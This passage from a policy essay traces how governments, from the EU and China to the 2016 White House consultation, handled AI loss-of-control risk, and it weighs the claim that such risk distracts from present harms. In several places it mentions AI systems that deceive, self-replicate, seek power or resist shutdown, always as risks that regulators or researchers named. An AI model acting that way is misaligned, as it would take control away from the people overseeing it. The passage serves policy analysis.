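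The size threshold is low, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The human-level condition will therefore exclude more models than the size condition. The law describes the models as working towards targets that a human operator sets, but people who worry about loss of control doubt that models will always do this.

In Europe, the ethics guidelines helped produce a rule on human control of AI, though not through their passage on longer-term concerns. Their checklist for developers includes whether a system has a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The AI Act of 2024 cites the guidelines in its recitals, and its Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The rule exists because the experts treated human control as a requirement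 for ordinary systems. If they had raised it only in connection with superintelligence, it would probably have ended up in the footnote too. The European Parliament also requested a European agency for robotics and AI, but the Commission never created one.

Japan's influence was mostly diplomatic. Its officials took their principles to the G7 and the OECD. In May 2019, OECD members adopted AI principles, including that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. The Japanese government founded an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, and the summit influenced that decision more than the 2016 report did.

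China had an AI governance committee from 2019, and the committee's nonbinding principles called for continued research on the risks of more advanced AI. Its most relevant later publication, the 2021 norms on human control, was also nonbinding.

### China's position since 2023

The Chinese government has kept the vocabulary of its 2017 AI strategy in its diplomacy. In October 2023, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) called on countries to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley summit declaration, which warned of control problems when systems do not follow human intent.

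*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) describes a more specific warning in a 2024 document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The committee told companies that offer generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

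The same document has much more exact rules on forbidden content. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in one day. TC260 gave no comparable number or test for self-replication, partly because forbidden words are easier to count. The difference also shows that content control was the kind Chinese regulators had learned to enforce.

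Wasil and Durgin also quote Chinese scientists, including computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. But they searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are in China.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 went further, warning that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. In China's official guidance, "controllable" now clearly includes human control of AI. The framework is not law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but does not mention loss of control.

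## Why governments treated AI as a set of narrow applications

The Russian decree, the Japanese guidelines and the Beijing principles show that officials could write about strong AI or loss of control between 2016 and 2020. Most governments still described AI as a collection of tools for particular jobs. Some said this was because existing systems were narrow, experts thought superintelligence was remote, and the subject sounded like science fiction. Observers infer other causes that a ministry would be unlikely to state publicly, such as pressure from industry, the priorities of economic ministries and a shortage of expertise. Since officials may have had motives they didn't give, it helps to compare all these explanations with what different governments did.

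### What people told the White House in 2016

The replies to a public request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) are some of the best evidence of what officials heard. The notice, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2016), gave people less than four weeks to reply and limited replies to 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the replies that September, but the number of replies is a poor guide to the balance of opinion. The published collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2016), contains two identical replies from the research company X and three comments from one person.

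Two professional societies played down superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had over 3,000 members, told OSTP that most AI researchers were skeptical of the idea as Bostrom had presented it. AAAI thought that successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into thinking that AI had general intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) wrote that most experts thought broad, superhuman intelligence was decades away and might never arrive.

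The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, dismissed fears of "rogue AI" because it thought those fears assumed machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked officials to avoid talking about doomsday scenarios and to regulate only when harm became a realistic prospect.

Bostrom, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price took the opposite side. Nate Soares's submission for MIRI answers the Chamber well, although he did not write it as a reply. He explained that researchers feared a system would pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals differed from what people intended, not that machines would become conscious and rebel. The Future of Life Institute compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

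Price thought machines might overtake human intelligence within the lifetimes of "our children and grandchildren". He recalled a partly joking estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good, who took a figure of £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the British economy and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But Good was serious when he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the enormous effect could be a loss.

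Several respondents who disagreed about superintelligence nevertheless wanted similar research.

| Respondent | View of the long-term danger | Research or support it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Most researchers skeptical | A funded discipline of AI safety engineering |
| ACM's AI group | Decades away, perhaps never | Ways to predict and guarantee how learning systems behave |
| US Chamber of Commerce | A misunderstanding of AI | Basic research on safety and bias |
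| Niskanen Center | Entirely speculative for now | No programme of its own, but it quoted a call for AI safety research with approval |
| Bostrom | Possible in the coming decades | Research on oversight, interruption, reward hacking and learning human values |
| MIRI | Goals may not match what people intend | Research towards strong guarantees about advanced systems |
| Future of Life Institute | Alignment with human values is not automatic | More money for safety research, including on control and verification |
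| Huw Price | Possible within two generations | Academic, technical and policy coordination |

The overlap was greatest between AAAI and Bostrom. AAAI wanted software that could detect dangerous behaviour and shut a system down safely, while Bostrom wanted to know how to stop a system from resisting such a shutdown. These are two parts of the same engineering problem, although AAAI thought losing control of AI was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Google and X also endorsed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the research agendas Bostrom asked the government to support.

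The White House could therefore have funded much of this work without deciding who was right about superintelligence. It did recommend building a field of AI safety engineering, a name AAAI had also used.

Bostrom and MIRI also agreed with industry that it was too early to regulate. Bostrom called regulation on the basis of long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable", and MIRI opposed broad regulatory intervention. Bill Hibbard, who wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems, was an exception. Business lobbying alone does not explain the lack of rules on superintelligence, because two of the leading organisations worried about it did not want such rules yet.

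### The reasons that officials gave

The simplest explanation is that governments wrote about the AI that already existed. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) took the same approach. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), examined eight areas of city life, such as transport, health care and education. The 17-member panel, which included the law professor Ryan Calo, found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humankind. GeekWire summarised this as advice not to worry about a robot uprising for at least the next 15 years.

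Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the project's standing committee and the panel respectively, later explained this focus in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the report dealt with specialized technologies increasingly common in daily life, while generalized intelligence was "much further from realization". That focus was sensible for a study of AI in 2030, but a panel looking 15 years ahead gives no grounds for reassurance about the 15 years after that, and a ministry that borrowed its conclusion could easily have forgotten the time limit.

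Officials also cited expert opinion. AAAI and the ACM group offered no survey to support their claims about what most researchers believed, but the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, another member of the Stanford panel, published one in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He asked 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. Of these, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 25% said never, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, and none said within ten years.

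Etzioni's poll is good evidence that most prominent researchers thought superintelligence was not close, but weaker evidence that they thought it was no cause for concern. He asked about timing, not danger, and "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 300. Bostrom himself told OSTP that AI might not be powerful enough to threaten society for decades. The two sides therefore disagreed less about timing than about whether to start preparing. The belief that superintelligence was far off can explain why governments wrote no rules for it, but not why most did not fund research or ask anyone to follow progress.

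The association with science fiction probably made the subject harder to raise. The White House report, Obama and Villani all connected it with fiction or fantasy, as did some members of the public. One citizen began his reply to OSTP by asking whether officials had seen *Terminator*. He then made a better argument, imagining a machine that understood it could be turned off and did not want that to happen. This is close to the problem Bostrom wanted researchers to study.

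The ACM group worried, more practically, that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI were both harmful, and that disappointment with AI could cause a backlash against research. AI researchers had reason to fear this after the funding cuts of earlier AI winters. In 2017, the House of Lords heard similar warnings about public hostility. Fear of a backlash is a reason to write carefully about a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

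The European Parliament's resolution on robotics suggests that fiction itself was not always the obstacle. The members who cut the warning about human survival apparently accepted references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Jewish legend in the opening of the adopted text.

### The causes that observers infer

Ministries that wanted growth wrote many of the plans. The departments responsible for business or economic affairs published the Swedish, Finnish and Danish strategies, and the economics, research and labour ministries shared responsibility for Germany's. Civil servants told to help companies adopt AI have little reason to add a chapter on human extinction. Competition had a similar effect, because a government that fears falling behind sees having too little AI as the main danger.

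Companies and their allies also asked officials not to encourage alarm. The Internet Association, a trade group for almost 40 companies, told OSTP that "artificial intelligence is not a science fiction technology". It advised officials to define what AI is and is not, because an open debate on this could lead to unnecessary policies driven by fear. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further and asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI would wipe out humanity.

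But these requests do not prove that industry changed what governments wrote. AAAI and the ACM group gave similar advice. Although researchers had an interest in continued funding, they were not trying to sell products. Opinions within industry also varied. In an extract that MIRI reprinted, Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public money could help researchers work early on aligning AI with its users' values.

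DeepMind was more reserved. Bostrom listed two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns, but the company's submission to OSTP did not mention superintelligence. It described AI as a tool that people would "design, control and direct", and its strongest warning was about autonomous weapons. Companies and governments may both leave out subjects that their leaders take seriously.

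Better evidence of pressure from companies comes from the drafting of particular texts. Examples include Preferred Networks' departure from the Japanese panel and Thomas Metzinger's account of the European ethics guidelines. Companies resisted proposals on control in these cases, but this does not show that they kept the subject out of strategies where nobody had proposed it.

Governments also lacked people who understood the technology. Baum (2016), who researches global catastrophic risk, blamed this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on weak links between government and computer scientists, high salaries at AI companies and the industry's libertarian dislike of regulation. AAAI recommended more in-house expertise, and the Stanford panel wanted it at every level of government. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting on AI strategy, Duettmann, Afanasjeva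 and colleagues recommended closing the information gap between the people who build AI and those who regulate it, for instance between the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington.

Some governments nevertheless had access to experts on this subject. Bostrom told OSTP that in the previous year his group had informally advised the British prime minister's office, IARPA and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore. Japan's communications ministry later published guidelines on controllability, while the stated goals of the Finnish and Singaporean strategies include nothing on the subject. Advice to a foreign ministry may never have reached the officials who wrote the country's AI strategy.

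Officials who received good advice still needed a way to act on it. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, proposed that regulators first document actual harm to consumers, then show that existing law was inadequate, and finally demonstrate that a new rule's benefits would exceed its costs. Because artificial general intelligence did not exist, regulators could not document actual harm from it, however dangerous it might be.

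Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017) shows why present problems were easier for governments to handle. Calo grouped the main policy questions under justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and the effects of automation on taxes and jobs. Governments already had courts, defence departments, safety regulators and tax authorities to deal with these questions, but they had no equivalent institution for superintelligence.

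Even so, governments could pay for research, and Bostrom had supplied four topics he called "shovel ready". They could also follow progress. The NSTC, the council behind the White House report, had set up its AI subcommittee in May 2016 partly to monitor developments in industry. The lack of a policy instrument is a much better explanation for why governments wrote no rules than for why they did no research or monitoring.

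### What each explanation predicts

If one of these explanations is right, it should help predict which governments raised the subject.

| Explanation | Who should have raised the subject | Cases against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems were narrow | Hardly anyone before AI became more general, and many governments afterwards | Japan in 2016 and Russia in 2019 raised it early; most African strategies after ChatGPT largely left it out |
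| Experts thought superintelligence remote | Governments whose experts expected it soon | The EU's experts thought it very distant but still asked for regular assessments |
| Economic ministries wrote the plans | Parliaments, research agencies and security bodies | The House of Lords set it aside; Britain's 2021 strategy, mostly about investment and skills, took it seriously |
| Officials feared ridicule or a backlash | Officials who had less to fear from public opinion | Britain in 2021 admitted that general AI might sound like science fiction and discussed it anyway |
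| Firms argued against alarm | Governments on which firms had little influence | An industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent helped publish the Beijing principles |
| Governments lacked expertise or tools | Governments with the most expertise | The White House had expert advisers but concluded that the concerns should have little effect on policy |

The state of the technology and expert opinion were much the same for every government. They help explain why few governments discussed AGI or catastrophic risk, but they cannot explain why Japan discussed controllability while Sweden did not.

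The purpose of each document explains these differences better. In October 2016, the White House report set superintelligence aside, while the research plan called for research on controlling self-improving systems. The comparison is close to an experiment because both were written under the same president and with access to the same experts, although they had different authors. The most obvious difference is that the report gave policy advice and the plan listed scientific problems.

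An interest in growth can even lead a government to mention strong AI. Russia wanted to build it, and China included theories of general AI in its research programme, but both wrote much more about the benefits they hoped for than about losing control of AI. Economic motives may therefore affect whether a government writes about the benefits or the risks of general AI, as well as whether it mentions the subject.

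Fear of ridicule and pressure from firms are more convincing as explanations of how the documents were worded. The European experts, in their footnote, and the Chinese government committee, in its milder principle, both still called for continued attention but removed or hid the most controversial words.

These conclusions are tentative because only about a dozen cases are well documented and the explanations are connected. Economic ministries consult companies, for example, and experts' forecasts depend partly on what existing systems can do. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits cases one already knows.

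### The claim that long-term risk is a distraction

Some people thought governments were right to leave superintelligence out because discussing it would harm work on present problems. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted from the real problems of AI, such as racial and gender bias. Calo later argued that AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future, and that disproportionate attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms and discourage research on them.

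Calo's claim is hard to dispute because "disproportionate" attention is, by definition, too much. It is harder to say how much attention would be proportionate. The White House wrote about half a page on superintelligence and most strategies apparently included less, so attention to superintelligence was unlikely to make the first strategies neglect discrimination or jobs.

Baum answered the distraction argument on 6 October 2016, six days before the White House report. He thought governments and researchers could work on present and future dangers together in three ways. Researchers could aim to benefit society, rather than pursue greater capability for its own sake as they often had. They could also study how to prevent harmful side effects, such as a military drone killing civilians, or a future superintelligence attacking people when it was built to trade shares. Governments could build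 closer links with AI developers, which would make it easier to regulate both present and future systems.

Baum's argument is strongest for research, as the 2016 submissions show, and weaker for regulation, because a rule on biased hiring software would do little to control a superintelligence. He showed that some measures help with both problems, but this leaves open how to divide money and time among measures that help with only one.

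In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the division itself, arguing that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to combine four separate distinctions: whether a concern involves existing or future AI capabilities, whether its effects come soon or much later, how certain it is, and how extreme it is. These do not always go together. For example, a government could use existing facial recognition to suppress opposition for generations, which would be an extreme and lasting effect of today's technology. An official who excludes "long-term concerns" should therefore be able to say whether the reason is that the technology does not exist, the harm would come late, or the evidence is weak.

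*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed a political solution based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. AAAI and Bostrom could have made such an agreement in 2016, since both wanted the government to fund safety research even though AAAI doubted superintelligence and Bostrom feared it. But this approach cannot settle every dispute, because some measures make sense only to people who think the long-term danger is serious.

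O'Shaughnessy (2023) gave examples of such measures in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He warned that requiring government licences to train advanced AI would make it difficult for small businesses and open-source developers to compete. Belief in imminent superintelligence could also push the United States towards more extreme restrictions on China's access to technology. If that belief was wrong, these measures would do harm for very little benefit.

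O'Shaughnessy thought there were already signs of distraction. The voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and he argued that this largely excused the companies from dealing with problems in the products they were selling. He also feared that treating AI as a security issue would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have little or no voice.

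His warning about who takes part in decisions is persuasive whatever one thinks of superintelligence. His technical doubts look weaker in 2026. He suggested that rising costs and a shortage of good data might slow progress, but models have since improved a great deal. He also wanted leaders to focus on present problems until there was evidence that superintelligence was more than science fiction. Like the White House in 2016, he did not say whether that evidence would arrive early enough for governments to prepare.

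Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

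The experiments are good evidence that people can fear extinction without caring less about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee has limited time and cannot spend the same morning on both superintelligence and hiring software. To test for that form of distraction, researchers would need to compare how ministries and parliaments divided their time, staff and money before and after they took up the long-term risks.
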